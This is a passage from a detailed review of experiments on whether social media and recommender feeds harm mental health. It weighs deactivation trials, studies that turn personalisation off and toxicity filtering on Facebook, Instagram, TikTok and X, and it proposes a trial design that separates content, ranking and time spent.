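Social media can therefore harm mental health without a recommender, if the comparison explanation is right. Evidence that a modern platform harms people does not by itself show that its feed is the cause. Braghieri and colleagues suggest that ranking and video may have made the effects worse, but that a wider and more varied group of users could weaken comparison with peers. They cannot test either possibility with their data.

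The effects on anorexia and bulimia were close to zero. This is the most relevant result for eating disorders, but early Facebook did not have feeds that deliver dieting videos, so the result provides little evidence about their effects.

### Paying people to leave

In 2018, the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow ran the first large deactivation experiment on Facebook. They recruited 1,661 users and paid a random group to quit for the four weeks before the US midterm elections (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2025, *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*). Those who quit became less informed about the news and less politically polarised, and reported feeling happier, less anxious and less depressed. Depression improved by about 0.09 standard deviations.

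Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). They studied the two platforms separately, with adults who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day. They offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay away for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week, so the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks. Because both groups left for a while, participants had less reason to think that the researchers expected only some of them to feel better.

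Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the previous four weeks. The estimates below are for people who stayed away because of the payment, compared with normal use.

| Result | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants at the start | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in overall emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Improvement in happiness | 0.064 SD | 0.044 SD |
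| Improvement in depression | 0.039 SD | 0.026 SD |
| Improvement in anxiety | 0.028 SD | 0.024 SD |
| Fall in daily time on the platform's app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Fall in daily time on all phone apps | 9 minutes | No clear change |

The overall Facebook result is statistically solid. The Instagram result is significant on its own, but not after correcting for the many outcomes in the experiment, most of them political. The average improvement across the two platforms and three questions is equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

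Allcott and colleagues compare these effects with those of psychological treatments such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy, which improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%. These are small benefits for any one person, but leaving an app is much easier to arrange than a course of therapy.

### Who felt better, and where the time went

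Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram, improving by 0.111 SD. The estimates for older women and for men were less than half as large, and none was clearly different from zero. If 10% of young women scored above a symptom cutoff and all of them improved by 0.111 SD, about 18 in every 1,000 young women would drop below the cutoff, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

This result fits concerns about young women and body image, but Allcott and colleagues did not plan the comparison in advance. The differences between the four age and gender groups were also not quite statistically significant. None of the three questions concerned body image, so the experiment cannot show whether these women felt better because they saw fewer idealised bodies.

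On Facebook the age pattern was reversed, with larger benefits for people over 35. Improvement on either platform did not clearly depend on how heavily people had used it or how they had felt at the start. The 2018 experiment, by contrast, found greater benefits for people who began in a worse emotional state.

Phone records from about a quarter of participants show that people who left Facebook spent roughly three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. Use of TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and web browsers each rose by a few minutes a day. So the Instagram experiment mostly compared Instagram with other apps, some of which also had recommended feeds, and it would not detect any harm that those apps share with Instagram.

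In autumn 2020, recommended posts were not yet an established part of Instagram's main feed, so the same experiment today would remove far more recommended video.

The sample was also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users, and fewer than 1% of them completed the study. Allcott and colleagues weighted the results to match all users on characteristics such as race, education and political party, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences. For example, people who depend on Instagram for support might be less willing to leave it for $25 a week than people who already want to quit.

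Allcott and colleagues also applied the standard non-experimental methods of survey research to data from their experiment. The results were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign, both when they compared different people and when they followed the same people over time. The mixed results of long-term studies of adolescents could therefore partly reflect the methods those studies used.

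### What the smaller trials add

Seven earlier experiments with breaks of at least a week, including the 2018 one, found improvements of 0.02 to 0.47 SD. Allcott and colleagues calculated an average of 0.11 SD, giving more weight to the more precise studies. The largest effect came from a one-week trial with only 140 people. Small trials often produce extreme results by chance, and striking results may be more likely to be published.

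*The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) combined trials in which people limited or stopped their social media use. According to Yaraloop's *What Happens When You Actually Quit Social Media?*, the analysis covered 32 trials and 5,544 participants, with an average age of 23. Restriction improved well-being slightly, but results varied between trials. Burnell and colleagues conclude that this gives "only weak support" for restriction and recommend studying how particular effects arise instead of simply cutting screen time.

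The average trial in that analysis had about 173 participants, too few to reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.43 SD. Most trials of that size would therefore miss an effect as small as the 0.06 SD found in the 2020 Facebook experiment.

Other reviews reach different conclusions. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) pooled ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants and found a benefit. Petrova (2026), in *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*, describes a review in which people who gave up social media entirely felt neither better nor worse. Cutting down may work better than quitting because it leaves people in touch with friends, but the results may also differ because the reviews included different trials and outcomes.

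The length of the break might also matter. Christopher Ferguson analysed 27 experiments and found no significant average effect. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues objected in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* that he had not considered how long the restrictions lasted. They reanalysed the studies and concluded that restriction helps. A break of a day or two could leave people feeling cut off before any benefit appears, and averaging it with longer breaks would hide both effects.

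### Trials with young and distressed people

Much of the public debate concerns teenagers, but most trial participants are adults. *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (2025) is closer to that debate. It randomly assigned 220 young people with emotional distress to cut their smartphone use of social media or carry on as usual. Those who cut down had less depression, anxiety and fear of missing out. Thai and colleagues (2023), cited by Allcott and colleagues, found that cutting down also improved how distressed young people felt about their appearance and weight. These results suggest that vulnerable people may benefit more than the average user, but participants knew they were cutting down, which could have influenced their answers.

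The UK government has tried restricting social media for children aged 13 to 17. *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) describes three versions: a limit of 15 minutes a day, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and removal of the apps. The study relied on self-reports from a small group and was not designed to establish cause. eMarketer's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* reports that families found an overnight curfew easiest to keep, and that it brought the most consistent reported improvements in sleep. A curfew leaves the daytime feed unchanged, so better sleep would not show that the feed's content was the problem.

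### Meta's Project Mercury

Meta also ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen in 2020. The study became public through court filings by US school districts suing Meta. Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to internal documents quoted in the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts allege that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the results, and that it dismissed them internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its methodology was flawed.

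Meta's objection could be valid. People who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and may report that they do. Other deactivation experiments have the same problem, although it should be smaller when the comparison group is also asked to leave for a week, as in the study by Allcott and colleagues. Such a flaw is a reason to publish a study with its limitations or to run a better one, but it does not justify keeping the results private.

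The result points in the same direction as the published experiments, and the finding on social comparison fits the explanation that Braghieri and colleagues propose. But lawyers for one side chose the quoted passages, which do not give the size of the effects. The 2020 election experiment, which Meta also helped to run, had stronger safeguards. The outside academics had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

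### Does quitting alone for a few weeks test the real claim?

Critics of social media say that it has harmed a generation of teenagers who joined young, used it for years and grew up among classmates who did the same. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that small effects in existing trials are little evidence against this claim, because the trials typically ask people who have used social media for years to quit for a few weeks while almost everyone around them keeps using it.

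Joining social media may cause harm that quitting does not quickly undo. Felton imagines a girl who started using social media early and developed a habit of comparing herself with others. She may keep the habit during a three-week break, so a trial would find little improvement even if social media had caused the problem. An ideal study would compare 16-year-olds who had used social media for two years with similar 16-year-olds who had never used it. Existing trials instead compare long-term users with other long-term users who have just stopped.

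A longer break could bring larger benefits as old habits fade. Felton also acknowledges that people may instead feel better at first because the break is new, then return to their usual mood.

Felton gives most attention to the difference between quitting alone and quitting together. A girl who quits alone may still see posts on her friends' phones or pick up their worries, and she may feel left out, as Haidt and Rausch also argue. The two effects can be written as:

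- Effect of quitting alone = her score if only she quits − her score if nobody quits
- Effect of everyone quitting = her score if everyone quits − her score if nobody quits

A trial in which individuals quit while their friends stay on social media estimates only the effect of quitting alone. Suppose a girl scores 8 on a depression scale when everyone at her school uses Instagram and 7.7 when only she quits. If she would score 7 when everyone quits, the full benefit is 1 point, but the trial would measure only 0.3. If her classmates mainly support each other online and would lose touch without Instagram, her score might instead rise to 8.2 when everyone quits, leaving her worse off. The trial would still measure a benefit of 0.3 points.

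Felton is therefore right that small effects from quitting cannot rule out large effects from a whole generation joining. But the argument does not show that those large effects exist, and Felton does not claim that it does. It would apply whatever the trials had found, so it needs support from evidence on whole groups. Felton notes that economic conditions may also have harmed teenagers' mental health.

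The arrival of Facebook at US colleges is the closest these studies come to such evidence, because it involved joining, affected whole communities and let researchers follow the effects for up to two and a half years. It increased severe depression by 0.07 SD, while quitting Facebook alone in 2018 reduced depression by 0.09 SD. If effects on groups were many times larger than effects on individuals, we might expect the first figure to be much bigger than the second. Braghieri and colleagues consider the similarity consistent with most of the harm coming from a person's own use rather than other people's.

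That comparison has weaknesses because the two studies involved different age groups and very different versions of Facebook, and their questions about depression were not identical. The harm at colleges also grew with longer access, which supports Felton's point about duration. On the evidence so far, effects over years could well be larger than the trials suggest, but there is less evidence that other people's use multiplies them.

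### Quitting with the household

An Indonesian experiment tested part of the argument about quitting together. Researchers from Princeton University and the Indonesian polling firm SMRC recruited 1,502 adults in 30 provincial capitals, all regular users of at least one of five large platforms. They asked 399 to quit alone for a month and 701 to quit along with any willing adults in their household, according to SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026). The other 402 carried on as usual. Those who quit used an app to block social media, which should have made it harder to switch platforms.

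The table shows how each group's average score changed compared with the group that carried on, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Quit alone | Quit with household |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mental health (higher is better) | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Positive feelings (higher is better) | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Sleep quality (higher is better) | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| Anxiety (lower is better) | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| Depression (lower is better) | −2.1 | −1.4 |

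After adjusting for characteristics such as age and income, the researchers found that quitting alone significantly improved only sleep, while quitting with the household also significantly improved anxiety and overall mental health. Felton describes the experiment as suggestive evidence that quitting together has larger effects per person than quitting alone.

The evidence is weaker than this pattern of significant results implies. SMRC reports no direct test of the difference between quitting alone and quitting with the household. The household group was also much larger, so an effect of the same size was more likely to be statistically significant in that group. Depression improved more among those who quit alone. Household members who took part also received their own payments, and the extra money could have improved the mood at home.

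However, Felton reports that only about a third of the other household members stayed off social media, so the experiment may understate the effect of full participation. The behaviour of friends and classmates also matters more to a teenager than that of household members. A better test would assign whole year groups at school to quit together.

SMRC's conclusion that quitting restores users' mental health is stronger than its scores support. The average score for people who quit alone barely moved, from 71.7 to 71.8, while the average for those who carried on fell from 71.1 to 70.4, so most of the apparent benefit of quitting was avoiding that decline.

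### What Australia's age limit can reveal

Australia began restricting social media accounts for under-16s on 10 December 2025, according to *Beyond the Ban* (Putri, 2026). This restriction is much closer than any trial to the collective change that Felton describes. No evaluation of its effect on young people's mental health appears to have been published yet, so it is too early to claim that it has worked or failed in this respect.

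Researchers could compare changes in Australia with changes in similar countries that had no limit. Indonesia began its own restrictions on 28 March 2026, and the UK aims to fully enforce a limit in spring 2027. Researchers could use these dates as they used the staggered arrival of Facebook at colleges, with countries that have not yet acted as the comparison group. But there are far fewer countries than colleges, and an election, a recession or a change in school policy in one of them could distort the result. Felton adds that such methods are more convincing for short-term effects than for effects over many years.

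The first results will mostly concern quitting, because many Australian teenagers already had accounts when the limit began. Evidence about joining will take longer. A child who was 10 in December 2025 could reach 16 without ever having an account, and researchers could compare that age group with older ones who joined at 12 or 13. The younger group would still have older siblings and schoolmates on social media, so other people's use would still affect them to some extent.

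Enforcement will also affect the results. If most under-16s keep their accounts or open new ones, unchanged mental health would reflect the policy's failure to reduce use and would be weak evidence about whether use is harmful. Evaluations therefore need records of what teenagers do on their phones as well as questionnaires about how they feel.

Even a well-enforced limit would not isolate the effect of the recommended feed, because teenagers would lose group chats along with dieting videos. If their mental health doesn't change on average, some may still have benefited from seeing fewer harmful posts while others were hurt by losing friends' support. Some may also move to services that the limit doesn't cover and that have their own recommended feeds.

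Researchers could help separate the effects of content and hours of use by collecting viewing histories from before teenagers lost their accounts. If body image improved most among teenagers whose feeds had the most appearance-focused content, and did not improve among equally heavy users with other kinds of feed, the content would be a more likely cause than the hours. Even then, teenagers with such feeds may have differed from the start, for example in how much they worried about their looks. Researchers could test the effect of content more directly by studying a policy that let teenagers keep their accounts but changed how the platform chose their posts.

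## Can harm be traced to the design of the feed?

No published experiment has shown that changing how a feed chooses posts improves users' mental health. People who turn personalisation off use TikTok less and control their use better, but researchers have found no measurable change in their mental health. Even leaving a platform altogether has modest effects, and these trials were too small to detect effects of that size. The strongest sign of harm from ranking comes from Instagram's introduction of a ranked feed in 2016.

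### Four possible causes

If someone feels worse after a year on TikTok, the cause might be access to the app, the time spent on it, the posts it carries, or the way the recommender ranks those posts.

| Possible cause | Example of how it could do harm | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Classmates compare and judge each other on the app | Add or remove accounts |
| Time | Scrolling replaces sleep | Limit hours without changing the feed |
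| Available posts | The app carries many videos that idealise thin bodies | Remove some of those videos |
| Ranking | The recommender sends those videos to people who linger on them | Keep the same videos but select and order them differently |

Quitting an app removes all four at once, so deactivation experiments cannot show which of them matters.

Even an experiment that changes only how a feed ranks posts can affect more than one thing. People usually spend less time on a less personalized feed, so the experiment partly measures the effect of spending less time there. Ranking also influences which posts exist, because creators make more of whatever the system spreads. A trial that changes the feeds of a few thousand people barely affects what creators make, so it misses that part of the effect.

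### Vulnerability and the comparison feed

Vulnerability affects what people watch, and therefore what the feed shows them. It also makes symptoms more likely whatever they see. Each arrow in this diagram runs from a cause to an effect.

```
Feed design ───────────┐
                       ▼
Vulnerability ──► Posts shown ──► Symptoms
      │                               ▲
      └───────────────────────────────┘
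```

Because of the arrow along the bottom, people who see more dieting posts would have more symptoms even if the posts were harmless. If the posts do some harm, a simple comparison exaggerates it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without any dieting posts a vulnerable user would score 9 on a symptom scale and another user would score 4, and that each dieting post per day adds 0.1 points. If the feed shows the vulnerable user 20 such posts a day and the other user five, they score 11 and 4.5. A survey would find a gap of 6.5 points for 15 extra posts, or 0.43 points per post, which is more than four times the true effect.

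Researchers can adjust for vulnerability, but only as well as they can measure it. Random assignment avoids this problem because a person's vulnerability cannot affect which feed design they get. A difference between the groups could still come from the posts they saw or the time they spent on the feed.

The size of the harm, like the size of amplification, depends on the comparison feed. The table continues the example of the vulnerable user, who sees 20 dieting posts a day.

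| Comparison feed | Dieting posts a day | Harm from the actual design |
|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts in time order | 15 | 0.5 points |
| Popular videos, the same for everyone | 4 | 1.6 points |
| Recommended feed without dieting posts | 0 | 2.0 points |

All three figures are correct answers to different questions. This user follows many dieting accounts, so a time-ordered feed would help only a little.

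### Turning personalisation off

In the EU, TikTok users can turn personalisation off, which fills the For You page with videos that are popular locally and worldwide. Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, tested the effect in a two-week experiment with 612 users. Turning personalisation off significantly reduced problematic (compulsive) use but had no measurable effect on mental health or on hostility between political camps.

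*Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2025 conference talk, appears to describe an earlier stage of the same experiment. According to the talk, the researchers registered their plans in advance, and the control group used TikTok as normal. Participants therefore knew whether their feed had changed. This could have biased their answers towards feeling better, but the trial found no improvement in mental health.

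Personalisation may also have benefits that offset some harm. In a separate survey of 500 people in the US, Masciantonio and Gugushvili found that users with more personalised feeds felt TikTok responded better to their preferences, and those who felt this also reported better moods. The survey cannot show cause, since people in a good mood may judge the app more kindly. But in the experiment, turning personalisation off did make TikTok seem less responsive.

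*For you vs. for everyone* (2025) reports a study in which researchers in Amsterdam followed 88 TikTok users through a normal week and then a week with a less personalised feed. Participants answered daily surveys and sent screenshots of their usage data. In the second week they opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it, controlled their use better and enjoyed it less. The reported results do not include mental health. Everyone had the normal week first, so a busier second week or the novelty of the change could explain part of the difference.

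The fall in enjoyment complicates the case for turning personalisation off. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, sessions get shorter if posts become less rewarding or easier to stop watching. Both may have happened, since less enjoyment suggests that posts became less rewarding and better self-control suggests that they became easier to stop watching. If so, people recovered some time but lost some of what they valued in the app.

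*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* describes a four-week experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in which researchers paid some participants to turn personalisation off and others to stop using the app. Those who turned it off used Douyin less after the experiment ended, reported working or studying more efficiently and had a lower opinion of the app. Those who quit went back to their usual level of use, and their mental health was worse than the control group's. The researchers report no such decline among people who only turned personalisation off.

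The result for quitting contradicts the larger Facebook experiments, in which people who quit felt slightly better. Douyin users may have lost a way to relax that they had not replaced after four weeks. The effect on later use is more useful for judging the feed's design. Four weeks without personalisation reduced later use, but four weeks without the app did not. People who kept using the duller version may have learned to expect less from the app, while people who quit still remembered the personalised feed when they returned.

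None of these trials singled out people whose feeds were dominated by dieting or appearance content. For someone whose feed is mostly football and comedy, turning personalisation off removes few or no dieting posts, and the popular videos that replace the old feed may show many attractive people.

### What a null result can rule out

A trial can miss a real effect if it has too few participants. The smallest effect that a trial with two equal groups will usually detect, in SD, is about

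(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

where *n* is the number of people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% two-sided test, which treats a difference as real only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which researchers call 80% power. The square root reflects the fact that averages from larger groups vary less by chance.

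If the 612 TikTok users formed two equal groups of 306, the smallest detectable effect was 2.8 × √(2/306), or about 0.23 SD.

| People per group | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 SD |
| 306 | 0.23 SD |
| 1,570 | 0.10 SD |
| 6,300 | 0.05 SD |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. In the 2020 election experiment, leaving Facebook for five extra weeks improved emotional state by 0.06 SD. If turning off TikTok's personalisation had the same effect, a trial with 306 people per group would have about an 11% chance of detecting it. Turning off one feature probably does less than leaving a platform, so a trial of this size was unlikely to detect an effect.

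The null result still rules out some possibilities. If the estimated effect had been exactly zero, its 95% confidence interval would have run from about −0.16 to 0.16 SD. That would make an average improvement of 0.3 SD, roughly the benefit of a course of psychological treatment, very unlikely, but an improvement of 0.1 SD would remain quite possible.

Researchers can detect smaller effects by measuring symptoms before the trial and adjusting for them. If scores before and after the trial correlate at 0.7, this adjustment reduces the unexplained variation by about half. A trial with 306 people per group can then detect effects as small as 0.16 SD, and a trial needs about 3,200 people per group to detect an effect of 0.05 SD.

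Recruiting the people most likely to benefit can reduce the required sample size much more. Suppose that turning personalisation off improves symptoms by 0.5 SD for one user in ten and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is then 0.05 SD, and a trial of ordinary users needs about 6,300 people per group to detect it. A trial that recruits only the affected tenth needs about 63 per group. Researchers don't know exactly who would benefit, but they could reasonably start with people who have eating disorders and people who often feel worse about their bodies after scrolling.

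### Turning an algorithm on

Most experiments take personalisation away from people who have had it for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested both removing and adding it on X, formerly Twitter, in summer 2023. They randomly assigned US users to a recommended feed or a time-ordered feed of the accounts they followed, and 4,965 people completed the seven-week experiment. About three-quarters of participants had been using the recommended feed beforehand.

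Neither turning X's algorithm on nor turning it off changed well-being significantly. The estimated decline in well-being was 0.033 SD after turning it on (95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported p-value, about −0.04 to 0.10) and 0.010 SD after turning it off (about −0.03 to 0.05). The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that turning the algorithm off improves average well-being by more than about 0.03 SD over seven weeks. This null result is much more informative than the one from TikTok. But participants were about 50 years old on average, X is largely a platform for text and news, and the survey asked about life satisfaction, not body image.

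The experiment also showed that a recommender can keep influencing a feed after a user turns it off. Turning the algorithm on shifted political opinions to the right, but turning it off did not shift them back. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this was partly because people kept following accounts that the algorithm had shown them. After the seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's time-ordered feeds would have been nine percentage points higher (a relative increase of 60%) for those who had used the algorithm than for those who had not.

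The same could happen to a teenager who follows 30 fitness accounts after seeing their videos on a recommended page and then switches to the time-ordered view. The teenager would still see fitness posts, so a trial comparing the two views would find little difference, even if the recommender had led the teenager to every one of those accounts. TikTok's non-personalised feed avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whom people follow, but it cannot undo habits or standards people have already acquired.

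Instagram switched from a time-ordered to a ranked feed in 2016, which makes it possible to test the effect of introducing ranking. In *The Dark Side of Social Media*, Mandile (2025) used a long-running Dutch survey to compare people who had Instagram accounts with people who used only other social media, before and after the change. Among teenagers, the mental health of Instagram users worsened relative to that of the others. Mandile found that neither reduced stigma nor a greater willingness to report problems could explain the result, and the evidence suggested that the mechanism was unfavourable social comparison.

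This is the most direct evidence that ranking itself can harm teenagers. The change mostly reordered posts from followed accounts, so it affected access and the available posts less than quitting does. But in August 2016 Instagram also introduced Stories, its format for posts that disappear after a day. Stories gave users another reason to open the app and compare themselves with friends, and comparing the periods before and after 2016 cannot easily separate its effect from that of ranking. The result also may not apply to a feed of recommended videos from strangers.

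### Hiding or promoting certain posts

Another way to test the feed is to change particular posts and leave the rest alone. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid rude and hostile posts, and people's symptoms got worse.

The researchers recruited US adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer. Participants installed a browser extension without knowing what it did. For a random 60% of them, the extension hid posts and comments that a language classifier predicted at least a third of human raters would call toxic. This cut toxic material from 7.75% to 0.05% of what that group saw. For the rest, the extension hid either nothing or a similar share of posts chosen at random.

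After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 SD worse in the filtered group (95% CI about 0.05 to 0.25; 664 people analyzed). Anxiety scores rose by 0.7 points on the 21-point GAD-7. Hiding random posts had no effect, so disruption of the feed doesn't explain the result. Symptoms were still elevated twelve weeks after the start. The effect was similar during the 2024 US election campaign and outside it.

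The share of people above a cutoff for moderate anxiety or depression rose by 12.1 percentage points, which looks too large for an average change of 0.15 SD. About 31% of participants were above one of the cutoffs at the start. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone's score shifted by 0.15 SD, that share would rise by only five or six points. Many participants may have started just below a cutoff, or chance may have inflated the figure. The researchers also used a slightly lower depression cutoff than usual, and with the standard cutoff the increase in depression was only marginally significant.

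Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think filtering made people lonelier. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, although fewer people answered that question because the researchers added it partway through the study. An argument between friends may be unpleasant to read, but a user can still learn from it what those friends care about. Consistent with this, symptoms worsened more among people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances. The effect was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 SD for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics.

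Most dieting videos are not rude, so the experiment doesn't show that hiding them would do harm. If loneliness is the explanation, hiding dieting videos by strangers on TikTok should harm viewers less than hiding posts by friends on Facebook. Removing posts from an eating disorder recovery community could do more harm, because members may know and rely on one another. A trial that hides appearance-focused content should therefore measure loneliness as well as body image.

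The result also needs to be replicated. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 730 did not complete the later survey or had no recorded activity. These losses were unrelated to whether people were in the filtered group, which supports the comparison between groups, but those who stayed may differ from those who left.

Some of the same researchers took part in a much larger experiment that tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 9,386 US desktop users over six months. Two rankings promoted "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Another two replaced some political posts, one with posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes about them. The last added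 news from reliable outlets.

Taken together, the new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being. They reduced hostility between political camps by about 0.03 SD, but users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The final survey had 3,739 respondents, enough to detect an average effect of about 0.1 SD without adjusting for baseline scores. The trial could have missed a smaller effect.

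These results need not conflict with the filtering experiment. Only one of the five rankings targeted toxic posts, and it moved them down instead of hiding them. Averaging its results with those of the other four would also dilute any effect. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce political hostility more, partly because creators would adapt to the new ranking. A platform-wide change could also have a larger effect on body image, if creators found that videos idealising thinness no longer spread.

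Other research has found that a single kind of post can both help and harm. In *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (2026), people exposed to news had more depression, stress and anxiety than others but less loneliness, and they took part in more discussions. A study that measured only symptoms or only loneliness would have missed part of this pattern.

### An experiment on bodies in TikTok videos

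Solheim and Wang have not yet published the main results of the experiment closest to the concern about appearance-focused content. Their registered plan, *Social Media, Body Image, and Economic Decisions* (2024), was to randomly assign 875 young women on TikTok to different content for two weeks. Half would see creators of certain body sizes through an account the researchers made, 30% would form an active control group, and 20% a passive one. Surveys over eight weeks would measure the women's body ideals, appreciation of their own bodies, mental health and attitudes to fat people.

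In a summary for the research centre J-PAL, Wang and Solheim say the treatment group would see plus-sized creators. They expected this to broaden the women's idea of beauty and so improve their well-being. With 875 participants, the trial can detect an effect of about 0.2 SD when comparing the treatment group with both control groups combined, but it could easily miss an effect of 0.1 SD. The women keep their own accounts and feeds, so the experiment tests the effect of adding certain posts to ordinary use. It also covers a longer period than laboratory studies do.

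Solheim and Wang (2026) report one finding from this experiment in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, the registration of a follow-up. They found that social media algorithms suggest more weight-loss content to users who show an interest in body positivity, but they do not report how much more. The recommender may link the two themes because the same people watch both, or because both kinds of video discuss body size.

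If so, a woman who looks for videos that make her feel better about her body may also get videos that encourage her to change it. Laboratory experiments that show people a few hand-picked body-positive videos would miss this harm, because it comes from what the recommender sends next. The finding resembles the one for recovery posts, which appeared in patients' feeds alongside posts promoting eating disorders. But the TikTok experiment has an advantage over donated histories, because the researchers randomly assigned which women would see the body-size content.

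The follow-up trial is meant to measure how the extra weight-loss videos affect viewers. Solheim and Wang planned to recruit at least 1,000 women aged 18 to 26 and ask them how much they would pay to avoid certain kinds of video. Each woman would then spend ten minutes with a simulated feed of 40 TikTok videos, skipping or replaying them as she liked.

| Simulated feed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
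| Mixed: neutral, body-positive, weight-loss and other videos | 55% |
| Neutral and body-positive videos | 15% |
| Neutral and weight-loss videos | 15% |
| Neutral videos only | 15% |

The study design can directly test whether watch time reflects what people want by showing whether women who would pay to avoid weight-loss videos still watch them for as long as other women do. The researchers would also measure mood and body appreciation after the ten minutes.

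Solheim and Wang say the follow-up can detect differences of 0.2 SD between the smaller groups. But with 1,000 participants, each of those groups would have about 150 women, and the smallest detectable effect under the formula above would be 0.32 SD. Detecting a difference of 0.2 SD would require more participants or very effective adjustment for baseline scores. Solheim and Wang planned to finish by the end of June 2026, and the field experiment's registration runs until June 2027. No results on well-being appear to have been published from either trial.

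### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would let everyone keep their account and would change posts, ranking and time separately. A platform could randomly assign volunteers to five versions of its app:

- **Current feed:** no change.
- **Fewer appearance posts:** the current ranking, with a cap on the share of appearance-focused content.
- **No passive signals:** the same available posts, ranked by likes, follows and stated interests but not by watch time.
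- **Both changes:** the cap, and ranking without passive signals.
- **Less time:** the current feed, with a daily limit that researchers adjust until use falls by as much as it does in the version without passive signals.

If the cap improves body image, appearance-focused posts were doing harm. If removing passive signals helps but an equal reduction in time does not, the likely cause is how the system ranks posts. If both help equally, that would suggest the cause is time spent on the feed. Combining the cap with the removal of passive signals would show whether ranking still matters once most appearance-focused posts are gone. Detecting that kind of difference takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size from either change alone.

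Participants should know that the study compares several feeds but not which one they have, although those with a time limit will notice it. The trial should last at least a year, with monthly questionnaires on body image, eating disorder symptoms, depression, anxiety and loneliness. Clinicians could interview people who cross a symptom cutoff and a random sample of those who do not. Short questions in the app could measure how people feel minutes after seeing a post. The trial would then cover all three links, from what the feed shows to lasting illness.

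A separate trial should give new users different feeds from their first day. Existing users bring followed accounts and habits from their old feed, as the experiment on X showed, so a trial of new users would come closer to showing how the recommender affects a newcomer. It would also partly answer Felton's objection that trials of quitting cannot show the effect of joining.

Most participants should be people who already feel bad about their bodies. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes 1,570 people per version, or about 800 with good baseline adjustment. To keep 800 after 30% drop out, the trial must start with about 1,150 per version, or 5,700 in total. In Meta's own study, about a fifth of teenagers often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. At that rate, researchers would have to screen roughly 29,000 teenagers to find enough participants. That is a lot for a university but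 not for Meta, which invited more than 13 million users to the 2020 deactivation experiment. Teenagers would need parental consent, and researchers would need a plan for anyone whose symptoms became dangerous.

Outside researchers cannot run this trial alone. The browser extensions used on Facebook, X and Reddit work only on desktop computers, while most people use TikTok and Instagram on their phones. The platform would have to supply, for each participant:

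- every post shown, its position and how long the person watched it;
- whether the post came from a followed account, a search or a recommendation;
- a topic label, with a sample of posts for researchers to check by hand;
- the posts that each of the other designs would have chosen at the same moment;
- a record of any changes to the recommender during the trial.

With the fourth item, researchers could calculate how much more exposure each person got from the actual design than they would have got from each alternative. Independent researchers should choose the main outcome in advance and control publication.

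Some evidence from companies is becoming public. *Measuring Risk* (2026), by KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, examines documents from US lawsuits and the risk assessments that EU law requires of very large platforms. Both sources contain information on how recommender systems can contribute to risks to young people's health. They can show what companies knew and measured, but they cannot replace an experiment that randomly assigns people to different feeds.

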